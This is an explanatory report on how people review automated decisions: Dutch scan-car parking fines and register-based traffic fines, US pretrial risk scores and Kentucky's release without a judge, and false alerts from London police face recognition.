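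The photograph behind a Dutch parking fine often doesn't show the fact that makes the fine wrong. This makes errors harder for reviewers to catch than in Australia, where camera reviewers could see in the photograph that an object resembling a phone was a wallet and reject the case.

### Traffic fines under the 1990 act

Before 1990, a Dutch driver who committed a minor traffic offence received an offer to settle the criminal case for a sum of money. Many drivers ignored it, and the state then had to summon them to a hearing with a judge, a prosecutor and a clerk. The Wahv, an act on the administrative enforcement of traffic rules, replaced the offer with a fine that people must pay unless they appeal. The act covers offences that are easy to establish objectively and cause no injury or damage, such as minor speeding. The amounts are fixed, so most of these fines are routine decisions.

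The first full evaluation of the act, de Wilde and Nauta's *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (2025), went to parliament in January 2026. About 75% of the fines follow automatic detection, for example by a speed camera. The cameras send photographs to the Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB), where officers assess each one by hand. If an officer decides to impose a fine, the agency's computer fills in the amount.

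Usually nobody has stopped the driver, so the fine goes to the vehicle's registered keeper. The keeper can't pass it on simply by naming the driver. The prosecutor must cancel the fine only if someone used the vehicle against the keeper's will, if a business had rented it out for no more than three months, or if the keeper no longer owned it. In *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this rule in a case brought by a man who said he had lent his car to someone else.

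### Offences found in a database

Software detects some offences by comparing registers, without a camera or anyone seeing the car. Every day the vehicle authority, RDW, checks its register of number plates against the registers of insurance and roadworthiness inspections to find, for example, cars that have a keeper but no insurance.

RDW then writes to the keeper, who has six weeks to show that the car was insured. This catches cases where the insurer forgot to register the policy or entered it incorrectly. If the keeper doesn't reply, an RDW officer normally imposes a fine. For a missed inspection, the fine can follow straight after detection. Before imposing either fine, RDW checks for relevant changes, such as the keeper's death.

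De Wilde and Nauta stress that an officer always decides whether to impose the fine, although people often call this automated enforcement. Dutch courts have disagreed about how much that officer must do. In 2015 the appeal court for traffic fines held that no competent officer had imposed such a fine, because it believed the process was fully automatic and left too little room for special circumstances. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in 2016, holding that the power to fine doesn't depend on first investigating whether there are special circumstances. An officer's decision can therefore be valid under the Wahv even if it adds little to what the registers show. This doesn't settle whether the decision would count as meaningful human involvement under data protection law.

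The European Court of Human Rights had already considered the register check in *Romet v. the Netherlands* (2012). Other people had used a man's stolen driving licence to register vehicles in his name, and he received the fines. The Court found that fining someone after a register check does not violate the presumption of innocence if the person has had a chance to explain why the fine is wrong.

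The check has also produced lawful fines that made little sense. If an owner scrapped a car, or kept a moped in pieces in a shed, without telling RDW, the register still showed an uninsured vehicle. The owner then got a new fine every three months for a single omission. RDW now fines people for lack of insurance at most twice a year, sends warnings and contacts those who are accumulating fines. Several agencies also meet to discuss the worst cases.

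### Appeals

A keeper who disagrees with a traffic fine first appeals to the public prosecutor. If the prosecutor rejects the appeal, the keeper can go to a district court judge, and cases with fines above €110 can be appealed further to a higher court. The courts charge no fee, but the keeper has to deposit money as security before the district judge will consider the case.

In 2023, people appealed just over 6% of fines to the prosecutor and won about a third of those appeals, so the prosecutor cancelled roughly 2% of all fines. Fewer than 1% of fines reached a judge.

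Appealing on behalf of a company or through a representative also requires the right written authorisation. Courts regularly refuse to consider appeals over leased cars because the paperwork is defective, even if the driver has a good case.

### What works, and fines that triple

De Wilde and Nauta conclude that the act works as parliament intended. It has greatly reduced the work of the police, prosecutors and judges, and the state eventually collects 93% of the fines. They consider the legal protection adequate in principle, although agencies still exchange some files by hand and occasionally lose them.

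Their strongest criticism concerns the amounts. Since 1994 the fines have risen by more than 220%, against about 70% for consumer prices, partly because governments used them to fill budget gaps. The fines are also about 30% higher than comparable fines under criminal law. Hart van Nederland's *Verkeersboetes in 2024 en 2025 volgens rechters te veel verhoogd* (2026) reports that judges cut fines to their 2023 level in three cases, while a judge in a fourth case left the amount unchanged. An officer who checks the photograph can't prevent this problem, because the officer can't change the amount.

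An unpaid fine rises by 50% after the first missed deadline and doubles after the second, so €100 becomes €150 and then €300. According to CJIB's *(Verkeers)boetes en oplopende betalingsproblemen* (2026), about 85% of people pay before any surcharge, but the agency sends around 1.2 million first reminders and 600,000 second ones a year. The agency wants parliament to lower the surcharges and suggests the system used in criminal law, which adds €20 and then 20% of the outstanding amount. Under that system, the same €100 fine would reach €144.

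The surcharges weigh most heavily on one kind of fine that comes out of the database check. The justice minister's answer to Van Nispen, Lahlah and colleagues (2024), *mankementen in het huidige boetesysteem in Nederland*, a set of parliamentary questions, gives these figures for fines imposed in 2023:

| | All Wahv fines | Uninsured vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fines | 8.4 million | 116,000 |
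| Original amounts | €764 million | €44 million |
| First surcharges | €59 million | €12 million |
| Second surcharges | €92 million | €25 million |

Uninsured vehicles account for 1.4% of the fines but about a quarter of the surcharges, partly because the fines for lacking insurance are high, at around €380 on average. Someone who can't afford insurance is probably also less able to pay the fine.

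The minister defended the surcharges by citing research that found they make people more likely to pay. Lost revenue is another obstacle to reducing them. Hart van Nederland's *Verkeersboetes op de schop?* (2026) describes a plan by two members of parliament to halve the surcharges, which would cost the state an estimated €46 million a year, and to make up for it with higher fines for dangerous driving. In *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (van Oosten, 2026), the letter that accompanied the evaluation, the minister said he intended to respond to its recommendations in September, but in late October the surcharges could still triple a fine.

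In an automated system, the surcharges mean that if a keeper is fined by mistake and never opens the letter, the state claims three times the original fine.

### From scan car to parking fine

Parking fines fall under a separate system. Municipalities charge a parking tax, and the "fine" is legally a demand for the unpaid tax plus up to €78.80 in costs. At least 40 municipalities enforce it with scan cars. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) surveyed nine of them for *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving*, published in April 2026.

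The first step is choosing the route. Some municipalities use planning software that assigns cars to neighbourhoods partly based on past fines, but the enforcement team always decides the exact route. More checks in a street lead to more fines there, which could justify still more checks. Suppliers say they prevent this by setting a minimum number of checks for every district. The authority still warns that the software could indirectly discriminate against some neighbourhoods.

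The scan car's driver switches the cameras on and off with paddles on the steering wheel, because the cameras would otherwise also photograph oncoming traffic. One supplier says its car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour. Software reads each number plate and looks it up in the National Parking Register, which lists permits and payments. If it finds a valid permit or payment, the system deletes the data and photographs immediately. Otherwise, it sends the number plate and photographs to the municipality or its contractor.

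A person then assesses the case, in one of three ways:

- In four municipalities, an officer in an office decides from the photographs.
- In three, the officer in the office can send a colleague to the car if something is unclear.
- In two, an officer always goes to the car before imposing a fine.

Officers in the office see several photographs and the number plate. Many also see the colour and model registered for that plate, or its history of fines. Their employers set no time limit, but the study cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that officers assess dozens of images a minute. If the officer clicks "yes", the municipality sends a fine by post or to the driver's digital government mailbox.

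The driver can file an objection with the municipality, which often has the contractor that issued the fine handle it. After that, the driver can go to court.

### What the camera cannot see

Suppose Noor stops in a paid parking bay to carry boxes into her sister's flat. Loading and unloading are exempt from the parking tax. A scan car passes while she is upstairs, photographs a closed, empty car and finds no payment. An officer checking the result from an office has no reason to doubt it, but an officer standing next to the car might see her come back for the next box.

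Other facts are missing for different reasons:

| What is wrong with the fine | Why the photographs and register don't show it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was loading or unloading | The car passes in a moment and takes still images | An officer at the car |
| The driver has a disabled parking permit | It is a paper card that belongs to a person, not to a number plate, and may be hard to see behind the windscreen | An officer at the car, or a digital link between the permit and the plate |
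| The driver had paid | A computer failure kept the payment out of the register | A second look at the register that night |
| The camera misread a dented plate | The register contains no payment for the wrong plate | A comparison with the colour and make of the car |

A misread plate is the easiest of these errors to catch from a desk, because the officer can also check the car's appearance, which doesn't depend on how the camera read the plate. If the register says the plate belongs to a red Fiat and the photograph shows a blue Volvo, the officer can see that something went wrong. In Noor's case the officer has no second source to check, so they approve the fine even if they work slowly and carefully.

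Automation bias, which the authority mentions as a risk, can make this worse. But training officers to be more sceptical would do little for Noor, because nothing in the photograph of Noor's car looks doubtful. For the same reason, a municipality's policy of sending someone only when a case is unclear would not help Noor either.

A reviewer who sees only the machine's data can correct its misreadings of those data, but not errors that can't be detected from them. Correcting those requires new information, which someone could get by visiting the car, consulting another database or asking the driver. RDW asks keepers to prove that they were insured and gives them six weeks to do so, but parking officers fine Noor without asking her anything.

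In *onterechte parkeerboetes door scanauto's*, a set of parliamentary questions about the study, Schilder (2026) asked whether such a high error rate made prior human review necessary. All nine municipalities already had it. Descriptions of these systems can easily leave out how careful the review is. According to Maastricht's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Parking enforcement using a mobile scanning vehicle*, someone assesses the photographs manually, but that would be true of both a careful check and a nearly useless one.

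### One fine in ten

The municipalities the authority surveyed issued about 1.2 million fines in 2024. Scaling by population, it estimated that the 40 largest municipalities issue 3 to 5 million a year. It had no direct measurement of how many fines are unjustified, so it used objections to estimate the share. About 10% of fines were cancelled after an objection. Since some people who receive an unjustified fine don't object, the authority concluded that the true share must be above 10%.

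DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) puts the number of wrong parking fines at 500,000 a year. That is 10% of 5 million fines, the top of the range. At 3 million fines, it would be 300,000.

The true share of unjustified fines is above 10%, but how far above depends on how many wrongly fined drivers object. It would be 10% if all of them objected and succeeded, 12.5% if four in five did, and 20% if only half did. The authority gives an example in which every 1,000 scans lead to one successful objection and one more unjustified fine that nobody contests. At 370 million scans a year, that is about 750,000 unjustified fines, or 15% of the total. The uncontested fine in this example is an assumption, which only a random sample of unchallenged fines could test.

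The estimate could also be too high, because some municipalities included fines they had cancelled for other reasons. For example, a municipality may let off a driver who paid but typed the wrong number plate, because the fine would be harsh even though the scan car made no mistake. The authority also says it lacks the data to compare scan cars with officers on foot, so its conclusion that scan cars have sharply increased the share of unjustified fines goes further than its evidence. Its claim that the total number of errors grows when a municipality checks many more cars is better supported.

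According to the study, municipalities can overlook how many fines are wrong because they often judge the system by how accurately it reads number plates, which it does very well. In the authority's example, the process wrongly fines only 0.2% of scanned cars, but those errors make up 15% of the fines. The authority recommends that municipalities track the share of fines that are wrong, called the false discovery rate (100% minus the precision).

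### What the 40 to 62% measures

DutchNews also reports that "just 40% to 62% of motorists stay the course and get the fine annulled". This is probably the share of objections that succeed. The study's text doesn't contain the range, but it estimates that drivers nationwide file 500,000 to 750,000 objections a year and win 300,000 to 450,000 of them, or 60%, which falls within the range. The range can't be a share of all fined drivers, because only about 10% of fines are cancelled, and nobody has measured what share of drivers with unjustified fines get them annulled.

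The share of objections upheld varies a lot between cities. According to research by the broadcaster NOS, reported by the magazine LINDA, Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75%, Amsterdam 66% and The Hague 37%. The Hague may be stricter about objections, or more people there may object without a good reason, so its lower rate doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes.

These rates cover only the people who object. About five in six fined drivers don't, and municipalities give them several reasons to stay silent:

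- **Little information.** None of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car in the fine at the time of the survey, and only one told people that they could see the photographs.
- **Payment comes first.** In seven of the nine, drivers had to pay while their objection was pending. Payment deadlines were as short as 14 days, compared with eight weeks for a traffic fine.
- **Letters that go unread.** People who receive their parking fines only in the digital mailbox get a payment reminder twice as often, according to NOS research cited in the study.

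The delay also lets fines pile up, because a scan car can return several times before the first letter arrives. An officer on foot used to leave a ticket under the windscreen wiper, so the driver found out the same day. One driver reported a new number plate to the municipality, which failed to store the change properly. The driver received nine unjustified fines and a wheel clamp, and had to object to each fine separately.

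### How the municipalities responded

Municipalities defended scan cars to the authority as an efficient way to get more people to pay for parking. Paid parking is meant to keep some cars out of busy centres, which works only if drivers expect checks. The law also forbids municipalities to profit from the fines, so there is less reason to suspect that they tolerate errors for the money.

Several municipalities have taken steps to limit the damage. Some use a "circuit breaker", a rule that stops the system after a set number of fines. One large city allows three fines in two weeks and then investigates. Others set a maximum of one a day. The study also found a limit of five a day, which offers little protection because a driver could still collect fifteen fines in three days. Some municipalities no longer require payment during an objection, and one large city planned to mention the scan car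 in its fines.

Not all of them saw a need for such measures. One smaller municipality had no limit and said it was up to drivers to get in touch. That works for people who notice the problem quickly and know whom to call.

These measures reduce the harm an error does, but most don't prevent the first unjustified fine. Sending an officer to check every car would prevent more of these fines, but would use up much of the time the scan car saves. A national app launched in 2024 offers disabled drivers a cheaper solution by linking a permit to up to three number plates, though it helps only those who can use the app or find someone to help them.

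### From parking tax to police fines

Parking enforcement is municipal and concerns a tax, so the GDPR applies to it rather than the rules for police. But parking tax and traffic fine enforcement are starting to use the same scan cars. In September 2025 Rotterdam began a trial in which scan cars also look for vehicles parked on the pavement. Parking there is a traffic offence under the Wahv, so the CJIB sends the fine. Groningen's rules for scan car data also cover both illegal and unpaid parking (Gemeente Groningen, 2023).

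The same problem arises when police officers approve camera fines from a desk, because they also see only what the machine recorded. This matters less for speeding, where the measured speed and the number plate establish nearly everything that must be proved under the law. That may be one reason the prosecutor cancels only about 2% of traffic fines while municipalities cancel about 10% of parking fines, although the two procedures are too different for a direct comparison.

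For other offences the missing fact can decide the case, as it did for the Western Australian drivers who didn't know that a passenger's seatbelt had slipped. If a police force removed the desk review from such fines, it would lose protection against misread plates and blurred photographs, but very little against errors like Noor's, which the review never did much to prevent.

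## Risk scores and release before trial in the United States

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score for the risk that the person will miss court or commit a crime. Unlike the Dutch officers who approve parking fines from photographs, the judge also has information that the score leaves out, such as the police account of the arrest and what the defendant says at the hearing. Researchers have tested whether judges use this information well enough to improve on decisions based on the score alone.

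In the first randomised trial with real judges, seeing a defendant's risk score didn't make their decisions measurably more accurate, but always following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. A study of judges elsewhere found that most did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Kentucky releases some lower-risk defendants without asking a judge.

### From criminal record to recommendation

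One widely used score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Suppose police in Madison, Wisconsin, arrest Tyler, who is 23, for shoplifting. The PSA uses nine factors, including his age, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear in court. It doesn't use his race or gender. Each factor adds a fixed number of points, and the totals produce three results:

- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk that he will miss a court date
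- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of new criminal activity
- a yes-or-no warning about new violent crime.

According to *Man and machine*, the March 2026 review of research on algorithms in court, the developers appear to have derived the points statistically from past cases and rounded them to whole numbers. The points therefore come from data, as in a learned system, but a clerk could add them up by hand.

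A second formula turns the three results into a recommendation. In Dane County, which includes Madison, it recommends either a signature bond, which lets Tyler go without paying anything, or cash bail, which he must deposit before he is released. People wrote this formula, and it reflects local choices such as how much risk the county will tolerate, so two counties could calculate the same scores for Tyler and give their judges different recommendations.

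Kentucky judges get the PSA as part of a phone call. According to *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026), staff must call a judge within 24 hours of a person's booking into jail, unless the person qualifies for automatic release. They give the judge the police citation, the defendant's court history, any records from other states, and a report with the scores and a recommendation. State law, as quoted by the Kentucky Court of Justice, requires judges to consider the risk assessment along with other factors.

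These scores are better than chance, but not by a wide margin. If you pick one defendant who later got into trouble and one who didn't, a score with no predictive value would rank the first as riskier half the time. For six pretrial tools, including the PSA, *Man and machine* cites results equivalent to ranking the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time. Nobody at a bail hearing can check whether a defendant will come back, the way a camera reviewer can check whether a driver is holding a phone.

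### The Dane County trial

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the trial in Dane County and first reported it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Judges received the PSA scores and recommendation in randomly selected cases. The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case, so they could also compare it with decisions judges made without seeing it.

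Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial:

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Recommendation was harsher than the judge | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

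Seeing the recommendation made judges agree with it only about 5.6 percentage points more often. *Man and machine* cites this trial for its claim that judges follow a risk tool 70% of the time, but in this analysis they agreed that often without seeing the recommendation. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence that judges rely on a machine. The score also had almost no effect on how often judges demanded cash bail, so it mainly changed which defendants had to pay.

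About 18% of the defendants missed a court date, 25% had new criminal activity and 5% had new violent criminal activity. A judge could err by demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway (a false positive), or by giving a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble. Judges with the score made about as many errors as judges without it, both overall and among men, women, white and non-white defendants separately.

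This doesn't rule out a small benefit. The analysis covers one tool in one county and about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. The researchers present it as an illustration of their method, with final results still to come. Cash bail also differs from detention. Some defendants pay it and go home, while others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because another authority wants to hold them.

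### What nobody learns about a detained defendant

Judging a release decision requires knowing what the defendant would do if released, which nobody can observe when a judge keeps the defendant in jail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it at a company that made small loans. The company knew which borrowers had repaid, but it couldn't know whether rejected applicants would have.

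Suppose a judge has decided 100 cases, and researchers work out what a machine would have done in each of them:

| Judge's decision | Machine's decision | Defendants | Got into trouble after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 55 | 5 |
| Release | Detain | 15 | 6 |
| Detain | Release | 10 | Unknown |
| Detain | Detain | 20 | Unknown |

The judge's and the machine's decisions differed only in the 25 cases in the middle rows, so only those cases affect the comparison. In the 15 cases in the second row, the judge wrongly released six people, while the machine would have wrongly detained nine, which is three more errors.

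The ten people in the third row could reverse that result. If all ten would have stayed out of trouble, the judge made ten errors there and the machine none, so the machine makes seven fewer errors overall. If all ten would have got into trouble, the machine makes 13 more errors overall. The data can't narrow this range without another assumption.

The ten would not necessarily have behaved like released people with the same score. The judge may have detained them for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat against a witness. In that case, they were probably more dangerous than their scores suggested.

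A randomised trial avoids the problem when it compares two groups of judges. Suppose judges without a score release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them get into trouble. Judges with a score release 720 of another 1,000, and 145 of them get into trouble. The cases were assigned at random, so the two groups of defendants should be similar. The judges with the score released 15 more people who stayed out of trouble and five more who didn't, so they made ten fewer errors overall. Researchers can calculate this without knowing what any detained person would have done.

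### Following the score every time

No case in the Dane County trial was decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well that would have worked, as in the example with 100 defendants. The range was still informative because the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision when the two differed. Among the cases decided without the score, the judge gave a signature bond in 195 where the formula favoured cash, so the researchers could see what those defendants did after release. The opposite happened in only 89 cases.

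The researchers found that following the score every time would have produced substantially more false positives than the judges did, especially for non-white defendants. It would also have produced more errors overall when predicting violent crime. The number of people wrongly let go would generally not have differed significantly. The researchers also gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the same information about each defendant, and it too was too harsh. This result is of little use for judging the much stronger models that now exist.

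The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judges imposed it in about 25%, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean judges are better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. With a less strict threshold, the same scores would have produced fewer false positives but might have let more of the risky defendants go.

Counting errors this way favors leniency when misconduct is rare, just as it favors a camera that flags nobody. Recommending a signature bond for everyone would almost certainly have led to fewer errors about violent crime than the judges made.

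The answer also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge over the score if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly letting someone go. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35, so the trial gives no clear answer to someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary demand for cash. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the data never clearly favoured the score.

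### Judges who overrule the machine

Earlier research was more favourable to algorithms. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with a more complex learned system. They dealt with selective labels by using the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would have detained, which shows how such people behave after release.

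*Man and machine* reports simulations suggesting that the system could reduce crime by up to 24.7% or detention by up to 41.9%. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people arrested for something minor.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied what happens when judges see an algorithm's recommendation and overrule it. Their 2023 working paper also used the random assignment of cases, among 62 judges. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, which shows that a person can improve on an algorithm's decisions, but that group was only about six judges.

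The researchers collected more details from the case reports to find out what the successful judges did differently. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one did not predict future misconduct particularly well. This suggests that both groups used information outside the score, but the successful judges chose more relevant details.

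Overruling a machine can also introduce bias. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia and found that judges departed from the recommendations partly according to defendants' age, job, marital status and race. Black defendants received longer sentences as a result. The recommendations also lost influence over time, which is evidence against the idea that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves.

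The studies by Ben-Michael and by Angelova tested different tools, judges and decisions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether judges are better than algorithms. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still make bad recommendations if its threshold is too strict. A few good judges can outperform an algorithm even if the average judge doesn't. *Man and machine* concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. It cites a 2019 review of 22 studies, which found small reductions in detention and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

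Pairing a person with an algorithm doesn't automatically combine their strengths. In a laboratory study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate, but they still did considerably worse than the algorithm alone. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the best rule was to show judges the score only in extreme cases, where the violence warning was on and both other scores were fairly high. Even that rule lowered the estimated error rate by just one percentage point.

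Whether judges see a risk score before or after forming their own view may also matter. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which participants judged cases from testimonies. When the machine's advice was wrong, people who had not yet seen it made more accurate initial judgments than people who had. When the advice was right, seeing it first had no clear advantage in the larger experiment. A court could therefore ask judges to record a provisional decision before they open the score, though the experiments didn't test this at bail hearings.

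### Kentucky's release without a judge

In Kentucky, some defendants can leave jail before any judge has looked at their case. The state's Supreme Court sets the criteria, and staff of its pretrial service apply them. Christopher, Rowe and Sturtevant (2024), in *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide*, describe the programme as covering people with a low or moderate risk score, unless they:

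- face a charge that the rules treat as a public safety concern
- face a charge of contempt, violating probation, jumping bail or violating a protection order
- have previously missed court or broken a condition of pretrial release.

The criteria have changed several times. From November 2015 each judge could choose whether to use the programme, and in January 2017 it became mandatory across the state. The Supreme Court expanded it in April 2020 because of the pandemic, then in August 2021 excluded people with a high risk of missing court (Minton, 2021, *Supreme Court releases order amending emergency release schedule*). A new version, the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol, replaced the old rules in January 2024.

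The protocol was still in use in 2026, according to Darcy. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Administrative Orders*, last updated in May 2026, showed no amendment after 2025. The Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* states that the protocol covers non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours and certain Class D felonies, the state's least serious class of felony.

People still do much of the work. One employee enters the details of the arrest and interviews the defendant, and another searches criminal records and calculates the score. If the defendant meets the criteria for release, the pretrial service releases them. If not, an employee calls a judge. The staff can catch factual mistakes, such as a record that belongs to someone else, but they don't consider whether the individual defendant deserves release. A computer could compare the score, charge and record with the criteria just as well,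 provided the information was correct.

In the year to June 2023, 28,111 district court cases ended in this kind of release, or 19% of the total. The following year there were 14,628, or 17%. The total number of cases fell almost as sharply, so the percentages better show how much the programme changed. The circuit courts, which deal with more serious charges, had only 23 such releases in the first year.

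These figures show how often Kentucky released people this way, but not how many returned to court or avoided new arrests. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, which campaigns for bail reform, argues that pandemic data show wider release doesn't compromise public safety. The evidence is encouraging, but the pandemic also changed policing, court hearings and daily life, so the effect of the releases is hard to isolate.

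The programme could at least reduce differences between judges, because a statewide rule applies the same criteria in every county. *Disparate Justice*, by the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, reports that the share of cases in which defendants were released without money conditions ranged from 5% in one county to 68% in another. Differences in the cases may explain some of that gap, but its size suggests that the county of arrest matters a lot.

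### Why automatic detention is harder to defend

Kentucky can release people who meet its criteria without a judge's decision, but only a judge can decide to keep someone in jail. If staff wrongly exclude someone from automatic release, that person waits for a judge and may still go home that day. A system that detained people automatically would also need to get the difficult cases right.

Detention also does immediate harm. Tyler could lose his job after a few days in jail. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy lists other risks, including a greater chance of being found guilty and of committing future crime. Tyler hasn't been convicted of anything, and a court can't give him back the time he spent in jail if the prediction was wrong.

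Another argument is that officials can measure the errors of automatic release but not those of automatic detention, a problem known as selective labels. If Kentucky automatically releases 1,000 people and 100 miss court, officials can count them and tighten the criteria. Nobody would know how many of 1,000 automatically detained people would have appeared in court if released. The programme could detain hundreds of harmless people for years without recording an error, and developers who retrained the system on its own results would have no data to correct it.

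American constitutional law also treats the two decisions differently. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that the state can't detain someone for long after a warrantless arrest unless a judicial officer finds probable cause. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), it allowed courts to detain dangerous defendants before trial, but relied partly on safeguards such as a hearing, a lawyer and a high standard of proof. A risk score couldn't replace that hearing. Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a similar approach to sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016), allowing judges to consider a risk score but warning against making it the determining factor.

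### Victims and public safety

The strongest reason to keep a judge is that a mistaken release can hurt someone other than the defendant. Suppose police arrest a man for trespassing in the garden of his former partner, Dana. He has no criminal record, so his score is low. The charge may count as a non-violent misdemeanour, and he hasn't violated a protection order because Dana never applied for one. But according to the arrest report, he has come to her house every night that week. A judge who read the report could order him to stay away from her, while an automated system that checked only his score, charge and record might release him without that order.

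A quick release can make this worse, because Dana may need a day to change her locks or find somewhere else to stay. Kentucky's constitution gives victims the right to be heard in proceedings about release, but if the defendant goes free without a hearing, Dana has no obvious opportunity to explain the danger.

Even a low risk of violent crime adds up over many cases. If only one in 500 of the 28,111 cases had led to a violent crime before trial, there would have been about 56 such crimes in a year. *Emptier Jails and Quicker Release*, from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supports the PSA, acknowledges the common fear that quick release with little financial burden will increase crime. Missed court dates matter too, because victims and witnesses may have taken time off work to attend.

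Supporters can reply that judges also release dangerous people. Amid a growing local debate about bail and public safety, *One decision, made in minutes* (Lyons, 2026) reviewed 70 felony cases in Hamilton County, Ohio, where judges make release decisions themselves. Cash bail doesn't reliably protect victims either, because a dangerous person with money can pay and leave.

To measure how much danger automatic release adds, we would have to compare it with what judges would have done. If judges would have released 80 of every 100 people in the programme anyway, only the other 20 could commit crimes that detention would have prevented. But judges might have released some of the 80 on conditions that protected someone like Dana.

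Kentucky could address part of this objection by sending every case with an identifiable victim to a judge and reserving automatic release for charges such as driving with a suspended licence. Judges would then have more calls to answer, and some people who pose no danger would spend longer in jail waiting for a judge's decision.

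## Face recognition alerts and police stops

London's police use cameras that compare every passing face with a list of people they want to find. If the software finds a close resemblance, an officer decides whether to stop the person. Like detention before trial, a stop takes effect at once, but the officer has to decide within moments on the pavement and work out who the person is.

False alerts are very rare compared with the number of faces scanned, but they can make up a large share of all alerts where few wanted people pass by. In the United States, police also search huge collections of photographs for unknown suspects, and several people have spent months in jail after a wrong match.

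### From watchlist to stop

The most detailed public description of a British deployment comes from a High Court ruling on the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain that officers first put photographs of the people they are looking for on a watchlist. The software turns each face into a set of numbers called a biometric template, then does the same for everyone who walks through the area the camera covers.

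Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold, which the Met has set at 0.64 since July 2024, the system sends an alert. A score of 0.64 doesn't mean a 64% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. If there is no alert, the system deletes the passer-by's template immediately and blurs the face in the footage that officers see.

After an alert, a trained officer compares the two images and considers whether anything, such as conditions at the scene, could have caused a false match. Under the Met's policy, officers must not stop someone automatically because of an alert, although they should generally approach the person. An alert alone shouldn't be enough for an arrest, a search or a detention, so officers should make further enquiries first. If someone resists, officers may act straight away and finish those enquiries afterwards.

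Even a correct alert doesn't always call for an arrest. The watchlist can include missing people and, in some deployments, victims of serious crime whom the police want to protect.

### Searching a database

According to Neighbourhood Watch's *Government launches consultation facial recognition technology*, British police use three types of face recognition: live, retrospective and operator-initiated. In the operator-initiated type, an officer photographs someone in front of them to identify that person.

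A retrospective search compares a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a bank's security camera, with faces in an existing database. Police use live cameras to find people they are already looking for, while a database search can point to someone nobody suspected. The offender may not be in the database, but someone in it will still be the closest match. A larger database contains more people who look like the offender.

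### When the only alert is wrong

Police usually report false alerts as a share of faces scanned. The Met's rate was 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or about three per million, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The share of alerts that are wrong would matter more to someone who has just been flagged.

Two London trials had similar rates of false alerts per face scanned, but the share of alerts that were wrong differed greatly. The Met's static cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The cameras also led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, so at most about one alert in 174 was wrong. The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, had scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London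 stations by June 2026. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the only alert was false.

By September, the rail trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that face recognition had not directly led to any arrests. Either few people on the watchlist used those stations while the cameras were on, or the software missed them. One false alert is too few to estimate the system's error rate with any confidence.

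The same effect appears if the false alert rate stays at three per million and only the number of wanted people changes. The first column here is invented:

| Wanted people correctly flagged, per million faces | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 1% |
| 30 | 3 | 9% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 100% |

The Met's ordinary deployments are close to the top row. In 2025 it scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The force counts 12 false alerts for that year, which would be at most 1.2% of all alerts. The High Court heard that there had already been 12 by 10 October, so either there were no more that year or the force repeated the earlier count. In Sussex, police had scanned 180,000 faces and received 61 alerts, none false, according to Biometric Update's *London police says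 facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

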